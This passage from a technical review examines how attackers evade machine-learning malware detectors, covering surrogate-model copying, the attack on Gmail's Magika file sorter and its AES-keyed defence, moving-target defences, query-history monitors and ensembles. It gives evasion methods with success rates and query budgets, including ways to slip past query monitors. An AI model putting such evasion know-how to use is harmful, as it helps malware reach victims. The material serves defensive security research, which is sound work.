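and can never exceed *b* + *u*. In an invented example, the early checks block 50 of 100 malicious files, upload 40 and clear 10. If the later models catch 90% of what they receive, the product detects 86 files. Attackers then alter the files so that the early checks block 10, upload 20 and clear 70. Detection falls to 28, and even perfect later models would raise it only to 30. The extractor for the early checks is on the customer's machine, so this is also the stage about which attackers can learn the most.

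Real products have some protection against this. Defender, for example, can query the cloud because of a model's score, a program's behaviour or the "mark of the web", a label that Windows attaches to files from the internet. An unfamiliar program that looks harmless may therefore still get a cloud check. But the cloud requests the full file only if it can't classify the program from the description, so an attacker who can make the description look convincingly harmless may still avoid the upload.

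A vendor could narrow the gap by also uploading a small random share of the files that the early checks clear. If each encounter had a 1% chance of triggering an upload, a file that reached 500 customers would have about a 99% chance of being uploaded at least once. A file made for a single victim would have a 1% chance, and the vendor would have to collect many harmless files to find it.

### Protecting the privacy of uploaded files

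Some researchers have tried to make uploads acceptable to customers who don't trust the service with their files. *BigBing* (Kucuk, Patil and colleagues, 2018) proposed a system in which each customer uploads only a fragment of a file. The proposal was a response to a reported leak of terabytes of corporate data, including passwords and trade secrets, through a security product that sent customers' files to VirusTotal, which shares what it receives with other security companies.

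In one version of BigBing, the customer's machine encrypts the file using the file's own hash as the key, so customers with the same file produce the same encrypted data. The machine then distributes the bytes among a fixed number of chunks, say four. A shared log shows which chunks the service already has, and each customer uploads one that is missing. The service can rebuild the file only after four customers have each sent a different chunk. A file held by four unrelated customers is unlikely to contain any one customer's secrets.

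The encryption matters because a fragment of an unencrypted file could contain a readable password. Even someone who knows the key needs every part of an encrypted block to decrypt it. With one of the four chunks missing, an attacker would need about 2⁶³ guesses on average to recover one 32-byte block.

BigBing delays malware detection. The service needs all four chunks to extract features, so it can't examine a new file until a fourth customer has encountered it. By contrast, Microsoft had the complete Bad Rabbit file within seconds of its first encounter. If an attacker alters a file separately for each victim, no version reaches a fourth customer, and the service never sees any of them. BigBing therefore gives the most privacy to the files that a vendor fighting evasion most needs to examine.

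BigBing trains a model suited to each customer's mix of programs and sends it to the customer, who classifies files locally instead of in the cloud. The service then doesn't have to scan every new variant, but both the model and its feature extractor are back on a machine that an attacker can inspect.

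## Can a secret or keyed extraction step stop attacks built on copied models?

Attackers can still train surrogate models when feature extraction runs on the vendor's servers. The vendor can make this harder by keeping details of the extraction method secret, or by making the method depend on a secret key, as encryption does, so that everything else can be public. Google tried both approaches on a model that sorts Gmail attachments. Attackers largely overcame the secret methods by training more surrogates. The key held up much better, at least against attackers who never query the real model.

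### Why a key is better than a secret method

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the principle that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key becomes public. Security engineers still follow it because many people learn how a product works, and a vendor can replace a leaked key without having to design a new method. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) applies this principle to image classifiers.

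Methods can also leak through a model's answers. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017) showed that a series of queries can reveal a network's architecture, its optimisation method and facts about its training data. This knowledge made attacks on the network more effective. They concluded that it is hard to draw a line between white-box and black-box models, which is a problem for any vendor whose defence depends on keeping its model a black box.

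Researchers first tried keys on image classifiers. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) assumes an attacker who knows the architecture and the training data and can observe the classifier's output for any image, but doesn't know the key. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) shuffles the pixels within each small block of an image in an order set by the key, and trains the classifier on the shuffled images. A block of *n* pixels has *n*! possible orders, or about 21 trillion for 16 pixels. The provider has to store the key securely on its server.

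The model learns from inputs transformed under such a key, so replacing the key makes the model useless until the vendor retrains it, as *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) acknowledges. Retraining may be easy for a small model, but it would be expensive for a network trained on 300 million files, like the one Kaspersky attacked.

Keys reduce transfer more in some cases than in others. In *Sitatapatra*, Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019) built keys into the layers of image networks and tested whether images altered to fool one network also fooled another with a different key. With one attack on a small network, the second network's accuracy on the altered images was 76% with keys and 27% without them. With a stronger attack on a larger network, accuracy was only about 21% with keys and 15% without, so the key barely reduced transfer.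 The defence was still useful in that case because an alarm built into the keyed network flagged 95.5% of the altered images.

### The attack on Gmail's file sorter

Gmail receives too many attachments to run every malware scanner on each one. It first checks for known signatures, then identifies the file type and sends the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. One of the models that identify file types is Magika, a neural network that Google open-sourced in 2024. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. If Magika misclassifies a PDF as another type, the PDF scanner may never examine the file.

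Milad Nasr and colleagues, most of them at Google, attacked the Magika model in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. Gmail was then using the same trained network that Google had published, so an attacker could download an exact copy and test attacks on it in private. Magika's developers had never claimed it was resistant to attack, and had invited people to look for files that fooled it.

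The attack fooled Magika on 90% of 1,130 files, ten from each of 113 types, by changing five bytes. The test did not check whether the files still opened. Nasr and colleagues then tested seven common formats, changing only bytes that each format allows to vary. The attack succeeded 90% of the time with 13 bytes changed, and always succeeded with more changes.

Thirteen bytes is a tiny part of a file that may be several megabytes long, but it is nearly 1% of what Magika reads. Because an attacker can make 100 changes if necessary, the number of changes required is more useful for comparing defences than for judging how safe any of them is.

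With Gmail's permission, the team also sent a malicious PDF through the live service to its own account, and Gmail delivered it. The file had to fool Magika and also get past simpler checks that sort attachments by other rules. The way it got past those checks could make some recipients less likely to open it. The 90% is the rate at which the attack fooled Magika, and the paper gives no comparable rate for getting malware through the whole of Gmail.

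### Hiding the seed, the design or the bytes

Google first responded by no longer using the published network in Gmail. An attacker then has to build surrogate models. Nasr and colleagues assumed a capable attacker who has Magika's public training code and can collect similar files. They gathered 20 million files for their own surrogates, then tested how much protection the vendor gets from keeping various details secret.

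The simplest secret is the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting values and the order of its training files. Retraining with a new seed gives a network that does the same job with different internal numbers. An attack built on one surrogate succeeded against this retrained network 35% of the time with ten changed bytes. An attacker who had the exact network succeeded 90% of the time with only five.

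Attackers can recover most of that loss by training several surrogates and looking for changes that fool all of them. A change that fools many surrogates probably exploits a mistake that most networks trained on this task share, including the vendor's, rather than one peculiar to a single surrogate. As the number of surrogates grew, the attack's success rate came close to that of an attack aimed directly at the target.

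A different architecture gave more protection against an attacker with a single surrogate, but the attacker could again respond by using varied surrogates. The team trained networks that had one to four convolutional layers and differed in other aspects of size and shape, requiring each to reach at least 95% accuracy. Attacks built on the whole group transferred better than attacks built on one network, although they could not guarantee success.

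Another option was to hide which bytes the model reads. The target still read 1,536 bytes in three pieces, but the pieces could differ in length and came from secret positions up to a few hundred bytes from the public ones. Of these tests, this one is the closest to what a cloud vendor might do, because it changes feature extraction itself. Hiding the positions sharply reduced the success of an attack built on one surrogate, but an attack built on as many as 4,096 surrogates, each trained on a random choice of positions, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

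The attacker can also narrow down the positions by sending test files to the real system and observing how it classifies them. In the experiment, this reduced the number of surrogates the attacker needed, though the attack still took more effort than attacking a model with no hidden positions.

A model that starts reading at byte 200 and one that starts at byte 210 read almost the same data and probably learn almost the same things. An attacker therefore needs only enough combinations that are roughly right, not the exact one. This weakness doesn't come from having too few possible secrets. If each of the three positions could take 400 values, there would be 64 million combinations, far more than 4,096. In the McAfee experiment, a crude guess about feature values left the attack much weaker, but the experiment tested only one surrogate of one kind, so it may have made this type of secrecy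 look stronger than it is.

### Training two models to disagree

Attacks transfer because the gradients of the two models point in similar directions, and a vendor can try to prevent that during training. Nasr and colleagues tested a technique called similarity unpairing, in which the vendor keeps one model private and adjusts the other before publishing it. The adjustment minimises

*L* = *L*ₓₑ + λ*C*ₛ

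where *L*ₓₑ measures the public model's mistakes on its ordinary task, *C*ₛ measures how closely its gradients align with those of the private model, and λ sets how much the alignment counts. For *C*ₛ they used the cosine of the angle between the gradients, the cos θ in the earlier formula for transfer attacks.

The public model stayed accurate, and attacks built on it alone transferred less often. But the technique only reduces transfer between one particular pair of models. An attacker who knows about it can use the public model to train further versions, and attacks needed far fewer changed bytes to reach a 90% success rate as the number of versions grew.

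Unpairing might still be useful to antivirus vendors, since many products put a small model on the customer's machine and a larger one in the cloud. Unpairing the two models during training would make the local model a poorer guide to the cloud model, but it would do little against surrogates that the attacker trains from scratch.

Most of these measures reduce accuracy on ordinary files only slightly, unlike the adversarial training that the team also tried. A vendor has little reason not to use a private seed and a private architecture. Such measures make an attack harder for someone with one surrogate and a limited budget, which may describe most attackers, but they do little to stop someone who can train hundreds of small networks.

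### Encrypting the input before the model reads it

The defence Google adopted replaces the secret positions with a secret key. It uses a single round of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a common encryption method that puts each 16-byte block of data through at least ten rounds. A normal round replaces each byte with another, rearranges the bytes, mixes them in groups of four and combines the result with material derived from the key.

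1. The system takes the usual 1,536 bytes from the file and splits them into 96 blocks of 16 bytes.
2. It puts every block through one round of AES under the same secret key.
3. It joins the transformed blocks in their original order and gives them to the network.
4. The network learns file types from these transformed bytes. When Gmail receives an attachment, the system applies the same transformation before the network reads it.

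The transformation doesn't destroy any information. Identical blocks stay identical, so if PDFs often contain a certain block near the beginning, the network can learn the transformed version of that block without decrypting it.

A surrogate trained under another key learns from quite different input values. The attacker can still work out which byte to change to fool the surrogate, but under the vendor's key the same change alters the network's input differently. Guessing a key that is nearly right doesn't help either. An AES key has at least 128 bits, which allows about 3 × 10³⁸ keys, and the attacker has no obvious way to pick a few thousand that together represent the rest.

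More rounds of AES would hide the original bytes better but make the transformed files harder for the network to learn from. If two blocks differ in one byte, they differ in four of their sixteen bytes after one normal round, so the network can still learn that they are similar. After two rounds, they differ in all sixteen. This matters because real files of the same type contain many nearly identical blocks. Nasr and colleagues found that accuracy dropped significantly as they added rounds. Accuracy also fell when they used a mode of AES that links each block to the one before it, so that an early difference affects everything after it.

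One round would be too weak for ordinary encryption, because anyone who had a few blocks from both before and after the transformation could work out the key with modest computing power. Here the transformed bytes stay inside Google's servers, and an outsider sees at most what Gmail does with the attachment. The defence therefore depends on keeping the keyed extractor in the cloud, since putting it on customers' machines would expose the key.

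To test the defence, the team trained 512 surrogates with different keys and seeds on similar data and searched for changes that fooled all of them. With 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded against the real model 20% of the time. Some of these successes may not have transferred from the surrogates, since changing that many bytes can cause a misclassification by chance.

This is a large improvement, but comparing it with the original 90% at 13 bytes exaggerates the key's effect. The earlier attacker had the exact network, while this one had only surrogates, and part of the difference comes from Gmail no longer using a model that anyone can download. It is fairer to compare this result with the attacks on models that had a private seed or private byte positions. Large groups of surrogates brought success rates against those models close to those of a direct attack, but 512 surrogates did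 not do so against the keyed model.

One round of the defence adds less than a microsecond per file, and three rounds add well under a millisecond. Google deployed the one-round version in Gmail, and the attacks in the paper no longer work there. The team also said it would publish the code for the defence but withhold the code for the attack. Publishing the defence fits Kerckhoffs's principle, because the code should not help an attacker who lacks the key. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) describes a newer public version of the model that recognises more than 200 file types, about twice as many as before.

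### What the key doesn't protect against

A query attack needs neither a surrogate nor the key, because the attacker queries the whole system, key included. Nasr and colleagues report that attacking the model directly works better than transferring an attack from a surrogate, and they acknowledge that an attacker who can make many queries could get around the defence.

Queries might even reveal the key. KIDS, an earlier system for detecting suspicious network traffic, used a secret key that affected both what it learned and the scores it gave. *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (2015) found that an attacker who could send it requests and get feedback needed only a small number of them to recover the key. That result may not apply to Gmail, because Gmail reveals less than a system that reports on each request, and because KIDS used its key differently. But the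 Magika experiments covered only transfer attacks, so they don't show how much of the key an attacker could learn from Gmail's responses. A vendor considering this defence should test that separately.

The key could also be stolen. A thief who also took the trained network could attack it directly, as if Google had published it. With only the key, the thief could train surrogates that transform their input exactly as the target does, and would be in roughly the same position as someone attacking a model with a private seed. If the vendor noticed the theft, it could choose a new key and retrain.

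A key also doesn't help prevent mistakes that an attacker can cause without knowing anything about the model. Nasr and colleagues found that changing a large number of bytes at random could still make the defended model fail, and they warn that attacks built on unrelated models might transfer to it. They claim only that having the open-source version no longer gives an attacker an advantage.

Using several keys would limit the damage if one were compromised. *The Taboo Trap* suggests that a vendor sell one version of a product to the mass market and another, with a different key, to industrial customers, so that an attacker can't practise on the cheap one and then attack the expensive one. A cloud antivirus vendor could similarly use separate models for home and business customers. But it would have to train and maintain each model, and an attacker who bought a business licence could still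 query the business model directly.

### From file types to malware

The defence may reduce accuracy so little because Magika identifies a file's type, not whether it is malicious. PDFs, ZIP archives and photographs differ so much that a network can tell them apart even after one round of AES. Nasr and colleagues suspect that this is why the defence works, and say that scrambling the input could do much more harm on tasks with subtler patterns.

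Malware detection is probably such a task. Malicious and harmless Windows programs have the same format and often share much of their code. A malware classifier also has to work at a very low false-positive rate, so even a slightly less accurate model could let through many more malicious files. The Magika results don't show how one round of AES would affect detection at such a rate.

The transformation also works better for models that read raw bytes than for models that use measured features. File size, for instance, is useful because 420 kilobytes is close to 421 and far from 9,000, and encrypting the number would destroy that order. Decision trees, which divide files at thresholds such as "larger than 500 kilobytes", would lose most of their ability to generalise. A monotonic classifier would lose its guarantee, which depends on a higher value meaning more of something.

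A vendor could also key other parts of the extractor, such as the hash functions of the Bloom filter that held Kaspersky's string features, so that an attacker wouldn't know which bits a string sets. This would prevent attacks that rely on two strings sharing a bit. It would do little about the main weakness Kaspersky found, because the classifier would learn to associate the same text with harmless programs under any key. A surrogate with a different key would learn the same association, so the attacker could add that text without knowing which bits it sets.

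A key helps most against changes that work only because of a model's exact parameters. It helps much less against an attacker who copies content typical of harmless software, which is the more natural attack for malware. No experiment has yet measured how much each kind of attack contributes to evasion of a cloud-hosted malware classifier. Until one does, Google's result is a good reason to try keyed preprocessing on models that read raw bytes, but not to expect the same protection.

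### Defences that keep changing the model

Another way to frustrate copying is to change the model while the attacker is studying it. In a moving-target defence, the vendor keeps several models and varies which of them answers, or replaces them from time to time, so that a surrogate trained on yesterday's verdicts may be a poor copy of today's system. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested four of these defences on malware data:

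- DeepMTD generates 20 variants of one neural network and replaces them when the system is idle.
- Morphence uses four variants of a network, three of them with adversarial training, and replaces them after a set number of queries.
- MTDeep chooses among five neural networks with probabilities that it calculates from game theory.
- StratDef chooses among models of different kinds, not just neural networks. Rashid and Such designed it themselves.

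The attackers in the main tests saw only verdicts and didn't know that they faced a moving-target defence. For the transfer attack, they labelled about 1,400 to 1,500 samples with the defence's verdicts and trained several kinds of surrogate model on them. For the query attack, they altered one malicious sample at a time, with at most 500 queries per sample.

| Data | Transfer attacks, average | Transfer attacks, highest | Query attacks, average | Query attacks, highest |
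|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps (DREBIN) | 56% | 96.3% | 72% | 99% |
| Android apps (AndroZoo) | 50.3% | 96.1% | 90.3% | 100% |
| Windows programs (SLEIPNIR) | 12.9% | 42.3% | 69% | 91% |

The figures are evasion rates. The transfer-attack rates count only altered samples that had already fooled the surrogates, so the share of all malware that evades detection would be lower. The query-attack averages also include three defences that don't move, which Rashid and Such used for comparison. All the attacks changed feature values rather than working programs. In the Windows data, attackers could add features but not remove them, which probably explains why transfer attacks did so much worse there.

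Even with these reservations, defences designed to be hard to copy performed poorly. Most of them did no better than a single neural network with adversarial training. Attackers could evade most of the defences with fewer than 100 queries on the Android data and fewer than 150 on the Windows data.

Two of the defences rarely changed models. DeepMTD replaces its models only when the system is idle, so a busy system keeps the old ones. MTDeep used the same model every time because its calculation gave that as the best strategy. Rashid and Such discovered this by submitting the same samples 100 times and checking whether the verdicts changed. An outsider could run the same check, and so could a vendor before relying on such a defence.

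Morphence does replace its models, but only after a set number of queries, which was 1,000 in the test. Rashid and Such submitted one sample 10,000 times, saw the verdict change between about 3,000 and 5,000 queries and again between about 7,000 and 8,000, and inferred a limit of 1,000 or less. One sample is weak evidence for an exact figure, and a vendor would probably notice someone scanning the same file 10,000 times. But an attacker doesn't need the exact figure, because most successful attacks took fewer than 150 queries and so could often finish before the models changed.

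StratDef did best against transfer attacks. On AndroZoo, they evaded it less than 1% of the time, although query attacks on the same data succeeded far more often. Its designers ran the comparison, so the result calls for some caution, but they also report its failures. For example, attackers who knew how common each feature was in harmless software could often evade it with queries. The designers attribute its advantage to using different families of models and actually varying its answers.

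That variation helps more in the cloud than on a single machine. On the Windows data, an altered sample that had evaded StratDef once evaded it again in about 53% of further attempts. If every sample had that chance each time, the probability of passing five times in a row would be about 4%. A cloud vendor that caught the file on any of those attempts could block it by its hash for every customer, as Microsoft did with Bad Rabbit. This wouldn't help against an attacker who makes a new file for each victim. The product might also block a harmless program one day and allow it the next.

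Keeping the defence's training data secret did not stop attackers from building useful copies. Attackers who had only the defence's verdicts on a much smaller set of samples sometimes built better surrogates than attackers who had the training data itself. Rashid and Such think the verdicts better captured the behaviour of the particular system, and that the larger training set may have led the surrogates to overfit.

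They advise designers to assume that attackers will learn the settings, which is close to Kerckhoffs's principle. They recommend changing models on a schedule that users can't influence and choosing models from different families, so that a sample that fools one is less likely to fool the next. They also point out that none of these defences can detect an attack in progress, and suggest adding a system that monitors queries.

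## Can the vendor stop attackers from learning through repeated scans?

An attacker who can't inspect the model or its features can still scan files and read the verdicts. Each verdict reveals very little, but an attacker can collect thousands of them.

If all possible files were points on a map, a line would separate those the classifier labels malicious from those it labels harmless. Each verdict shows which side of the line a file is on. An attacker who has a point on each side can test the point halfway between them, which halves the stretch where the line must lie. Ten such tests narrow it to about a thousandth of the original distance, and repeating the search from other starting points gradually traces the line.

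Attackers can't always test a midpoint between two files, because there may be no valid program halfway between them. But a query attack succeeds as soon as the classifier labels one working malicious file harmless. Copying the model requires verdicts on many existing files, as in Kaspersky's test on its own network.

### Hiding or blurring the score

The cheapest measure is to return a verdict without a score, which seems to leave the attacker working blind.

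Dang, Huang and Chang (2017), in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, tested this on PDFRATE and Hidost, two research detectors for malicious PDF files. Both normally produce scores, so the team changed them to return only "accept" or "reject". The simulated attacker knew nothing about the features or the training data, and could only make random changes to a file, scan the result, and check in a sandbox whether the file still did harm. It evaded both detectors with all 500 malicious files.

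The attack worked because an attacker can use verdicts in place of a score. If one version of a file needs only a few more random changes before the detector accepts it and another needs many, the first is probably closer to the decision boundary. The sandbox also shows how much more a file can be changed before it stops working, which no detector score contains.

Against PDFRATE, the verdict-only attack needed at most 494 queries for most files and up to 786 for the hardest. Against Hidost, it needed as few as 427. When Dang and colleagues made the detectors stricter by lowering their thresholds and capped each attack at 2,500 queries, the verdict-only attack did better than an earlier attack that could see scores. It evaded the strictest version of PDFRATE with 35% of files, compared with 26% for the earlier attack, and the stricter Hidost with 62%, compared with 50%. Lowering the threshold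 therefore protected PDFRATE far more than hiding its scores did, but a vendor with a tight limit on false alarms has little room to lower it.

Most antivirus vendors already withhold confidence scores from customers. Rigaki and Garcia (2022), in *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, know of no product that shows them.

Adding noise to a hidden score helps only if it changes some verdicts. Dang and colleagues suggest flipping verdicts at random when the score is close to the threshold, where few ordinary files fall, but they didn't test the idea. Suppose a vendor flips one such verdict in five. An attacker who scans each version five times and takes the majority answer will be wrong about 6% of the time instead of 20%. The attack then takes up to five times as many scans, which helps the vendor only if it also limits or watches queries.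 Random flipping also lets through some malware that the classifier would have caught.

### How many verdicts it takes to copy a detector

Rigaki and Garcia first copied three published classifiers for Windows programs, which they set to wrongly flag between 0.2% and 1% of harmless files. Their best copies, made with at most 25,000 verdicts per target, gave the same answer as the target on 97.8% to 99.1% of test files. They put the number of queries at under 4% of the size of the original training set, and the best design peaked after about 13,000 queries.

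Two features of the test made copying easier. The attacker's files came from the same collections as the target's training files, and agreement peaked at about 96% when they came from a different collection. The best surrogate also took each file's true label as an input. An attacker knows which files are malicious, but a surrogate given the true labels will naturally agree with an accurate target.

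Four commercial antivirus products were nearly as easy to copy. After 4,000 scans with each product, the best surrogates agreed with it on 96.9% to 99.0% of test files. The most successful design was trained on both a large public dataset and the product's verdicts. The attacker's choice of files to scan made little difference, since picking them at random lowered agreement by only 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points.

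The copies were less useful to an attacker than these figures suggest. The product with 99.0% agreement was right about 99.9% of the test files, so any accurate detector would have agreed with it almost as often. When Rigaki and Garcia used the copies to alter malware, the altered files did about as well against the products as files built against the three public classifiers, which an attacker could have downloaded without scanning anything.

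However, Yang, Wang and colleagues more recently copied 11 products, including Windows Defender, Kaspersky and ESET, in *Breaking the Black Box* (2026). Their copies agreed with the products on 97.4% of files on average, compared with 94.7% for Rigaki and Garcia's best method on the same products. One product, FProtect, was right about only 66% of the files, yet its copy agreed with it on 97.9%. An accurate malware detector would have disagreed with FProtect much more often, so the copy must have learned FProtect's mistakes.

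The new surrogates also predicted which parts of a file the verdict depended on. Malware altered using these predictions evaded the products' static scans 83.8% of the time on average, compared with 9.4% and 20.9% for two general-purpose attacks. In a separate check on 48 files, 44 still worked after being altered.

Seven months later, seven of the copies still agreed with the updated products on 95.9% of files, down from 97.5%. However, Yang and colleagues reused the original test files, and a vendor has little reason to change its verdict on old malware, so this result doesn't show that a copy stays accurate for new malware.

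### Limiting scans and requiring accounts

A useful limit on scans has to stop attackers without stopping customers, who may scan just as many files. Rigaki and Garcia collected about 20,000 different program files from fresh installations of two versions of Windows and some well-known software. A customer who scanned those machines would check five times as many files as it took to copy an antivirus product. The vendor could count only files it had never seen before. That would allow a much tighter limit for most customers, but not for software companies, which produce unfamiliar files all day.

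Query attacks may need far fewer scans. *REPLICANT* evaded seven Android detectors 78.8% of the time on average, using only their verdicts and no more than 20 queries per malicious app. It uses a strategy learned on a surrogate model to query the real detector only when a version of the app seems ready. A scan cap low enough to stop this attack would also stop a developer from checking 20 builds of a new app.

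At the other extreme, the attack by Yang and colleagues took about 67 scans per malicious file, or roughly 6.7 million for the 100,478 malicious files in one product's training set. A vendor would almost certainly notice that many, but most of the products in the study set no strict limit on scans.

Any limit per user also depends on knowing who the users are. At 100 scans per account per day, one account needs 40 days to make 4,000 scans, but 40 accounts need only one day. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) points out that some defences rely on linking queries to identifiable people, for example by account or internet address, and on those people rarely working together. Requiring accounts makes an attack more expensive. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) cites a defence that can force an attacker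 to open as many as 65 accounts to steal one model. An organised criminal group could probably afford that many.

### Remembering past queries

A vendor can also compare the contents of queries, because a query attack produces a series of similar files, whereas unrelated customers mostly scan unrelated ones. Query-history defences, which researchers call stateful defences, store recent queries and compare each new one with them. These defences began in image recognition. Rashid and Such (2023) built the first one for malware, *MalProtect*, and tested it on the same three datasets as their moving-target study.

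MalProtect keeps the last 10,000 queries from all users together, so an attacker gains nothing by opening more accounts. It rates each new file on several signs of attack:

- how closely the file resembles its nearest match in the history
- how many features it shares with an earlier file, since malware has to keep the features that do the harm
- whether it has an unusually large number of features
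- how badly an autoencoder reproduces it. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary files, and it does poorly on strange ones.

The first of these ratings is

*S* = (*D* − *m*) / *D*

where *D* is the average number of features in which two training files differ, and *m* is the number in which the new file differs from its nearest match. If training files differ in 50 features on average and the new file differs from an earlier query in only 5, *S* is 0.9. A small model trained on simulated attacks and ordinary use then combines the ratings into a decision. When it detects an attack, MalProtect answers "malicious", so the attacker can't easily tell that anything but the classifier is responding.

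The table shows average evasion rates for an attacker who has the classifier's training data. The second column shows the highest average without a query history, and the third shows MalProtect's best result.

| Data | No query history | MalProtect | Three earlier history defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps (AndroZoo) | 84% | 13% | 38–58% |
| Windows programs (SLEIPNIR) | 94% | 5% | 19–50% |
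| Android apps (DREBIN) | 91% | 6% | 62–71% |

MalProtect recognised these attacks after two to six queries. Checking the full history added at most 0.4 to 0.6 seconds per file, and a faster processor cut that by up to half.

MalProtect's decisions depended most on an autoencoder score that compares the new file with the training data and ignores the query history. Much of MalProtect's success therefore came from detecting unusual files rather than series of similar ones. The simulated attacks added features to a vector in random batches, which probably made the results look stranger than a carefully altered program would. Rashid and Such also tested an attacker who knew exactly how MalProtect worked, and evasion barely rose. They could run that test only on the Android data, and it covered only one way of adapting.

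Research on image classifiers gives reason for caution about relying on such a result. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, 2023) describes attacks that first learn what a defence treats as suspicious and then adjust their queries to avoid it. On several image datasets, this raised the attacks' success rate against recent defences that track query history from almost 0% to almost 100%. MalProtect's disguised answers may make this kind of learning harder, but its designers gave their adaptive attacker full knowledge from the start and didn't test one who learned by probing.

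### False alarms and the size of the history

Some honest customers also scan long series of similar files. A software company may scan every build of a program, and each build differs only slightly from the last. If the product wrongly flags one, the developers will probably change it and scan again until it passes, as an attacker would. Rashid and Such report that MalProtect's false-positive rate stayed close to that of the underlying classifier, but their harmless queries were randomly chosen files, so they didn't test customers like these. Because MalProtect answers "malicious" whenever it suspects an attack, mistaking the company for an attacker would block the company's own software.

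Researchers have studied the same problem with images, where successive frames from a security camera can look like an attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second check, which looks in the model's scores for signs that each query depends on earlier answers. The check can use scores that customers never see. Adding it kept false positives to 6% or less, compared with 42% for another leading defence. Even 6% would be far too high for antivirus, and the developer who keeps changing a wrongly flagged program might fail the second check too.

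Making the comparison less sensitive reduces false alarms but also misses more attacks. Hooda and colleagues proved this for defences that look for similar queries. In their simplest case, the defence reduces each query to a fingerprint and flags it if the fingerprint matches an earlier one. If the attacker's change alters the fingerprint with probability *p*, and the false-positive rate is *F*, the chance of detecting a query is at most

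1 − *p*(1 − *F*)

When *p* is 0.9 and the false-positive rate is 1%, the defence detects at most 10.9% of attack queries. Allowing a false-positive rate of 20% raises that maximum only to 28%.

A defence that has a low chance of catching each query can still detect a long attack. If that chance were 1% and independent for each query, the defence would catch at least one of 494 queries about 99% of the time, but at least one of 20 queries only 18% of the time. Monitoring query histories is therefore better suited to detecting attacks like the one on PDFRATE than those that do most of their learning on a surrogate.

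MalProtect would also have difficulty with the query volume of a real service. At the 2.3 billion queries a day that Microsoft reported in 2018, its history of 10,000 queries would fill up in less than half a second, so an attacker's first query would drop out before the second arrived. Rashid and Such acknowledge that spacing out queries might defeat their defence. They consider this less practical because the attacker would have to know the size of the history, but at Microsoft's volume an attacker wouldn't need to know it.

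MalProtect's delay grows in proportion to the number of stored queries, so searching a full day of Microsoft's traffic would take more than a day per file. The vendor could shorten the search by leaving out files it already knows and comparing short fingerprints instead of whole feature vectors. But Lee and colleagues evaded Blacklight, an image defence that uses fingerprints, by sending similar queries that had different fingerprints.

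Scan histories designed to find similar files are also poorly suited to detecting someone copying the model. In Rigaki and Garcia's experiment, 4,000 randomly chosen, unrelated files were enough to make a close copy. An attacker who submitted them through several accounts would look much like several ordinary customers.

### Scans the vendor never sees

All these measures work only if queries reach the vendor, but antivirus products also scan files on the customer's machine. Anyone can buy the product, install it on as many machines as they like and disconnect them from the internet. The vendor can't count or record these offline scans. Rigaki and Garcia disconnected their test machines to keep updates from disturbing the experiment, and Yang and colleagues used offline or isolated copies of the products. Neither study shows how closely an attacker could copy a cloud classifier.

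Rigaki and Garcia later reconnected their machines and scanned the altered malware again. The table shows detection rates for the more damaging of their two attacks, run with the type of surrogate that had best matched the products.

| Product | Original malware, offline | Altered malware, offline | Original malware, online | Altered malware, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0% | 56.2% | 88.9% | 58.2% |
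| 2 | 100% | 98.8% | 100% | 97.8% |
| 3 | 77.1% | 47.7% | 99.3% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 82.5% | 76.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Product 4 caught almost everything once it was online. Product 3 improved greatly but still missed far more altered files than originals, and Product 1 hardly improved. Reconnecting also let the products download updates, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the cloud models. Still, an attacker who had practised only offline would have badly misjudged two of the four products.

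A vendor can watch an attacker who practises online. Rigaki and Garcia also tried using the products themselves, instead of surrogates, to guide changes to malware. This worked better, but it was so slow that they stopped one run after 24 hours. Once connected, most of the products quickly detected the altered files. A vendor could slow attackers further by delaying its answers, though Rigaki and Garcia expect this would make surrogates more attractive.

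## Do ensembles and layered checks make evasion harder?

After fooling one of its own neural networks, Kaspersky argued that the rest of its product would still catch the malware. Many vendors could make the same argument, because most antivirus products combine several detectors. Extra detectors make evasion harder, but they add little if they make the same mistakes as the first or if the altered file never reaches them.

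Vendors can combine detectors in three ways:

- In a parallel ensemble, several models examine the same file, and a voting rule turns their verdicts into one.
- In a staged system, fast detectors settle the easy files and pass only the uncertain ones to slower detectors.
- A manipulation check looks for signs that someone has altered a file to fool a model.

In a parallel ensemble, the voting rule determines how many models an attacker has to fool. With five models and a majority vote, the attacker has to fool three. If a single vote can block a file, the attacker has to fool all five, but false alarms become more common because one model's mistake can block a harmless file.

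### Why different features matter more than extra models

Suppose two models each miss 200 of 1,000 altered malicious files, and the product blocks every file that either model flags. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second model catches 80% of the files the first one misses, and only 40 get through. If both models miss the same 200 files, all 200 get through, and adding more models that miss those files wouldn't help.

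Models that read the same features are often closer to the second case, because an attack can transfer between them just as it does from a surrogate to the real model. *DeepTrust* (2025), a study of Android malware detection, applies this argument to staged systems. If the stages have similar internal representations of files, a file that evades the first stage will probably evade the others, however accurate each stage is.

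*A Multi-task Mixture of Experts Framework for Malware Classification* (2026) tested whether mixing different types of model helps when they all read the same features. In a mixture of experts, a small network decides how much weight to give each model. Mixing types brought no benefit, as 14.23% of altered malware evaded the mixed system, compared with 13.66% when all the models were of one type. A third arrangement of the models cut the rate to 6.58%, which suggests that how a system combines its models can matter more than their variety.

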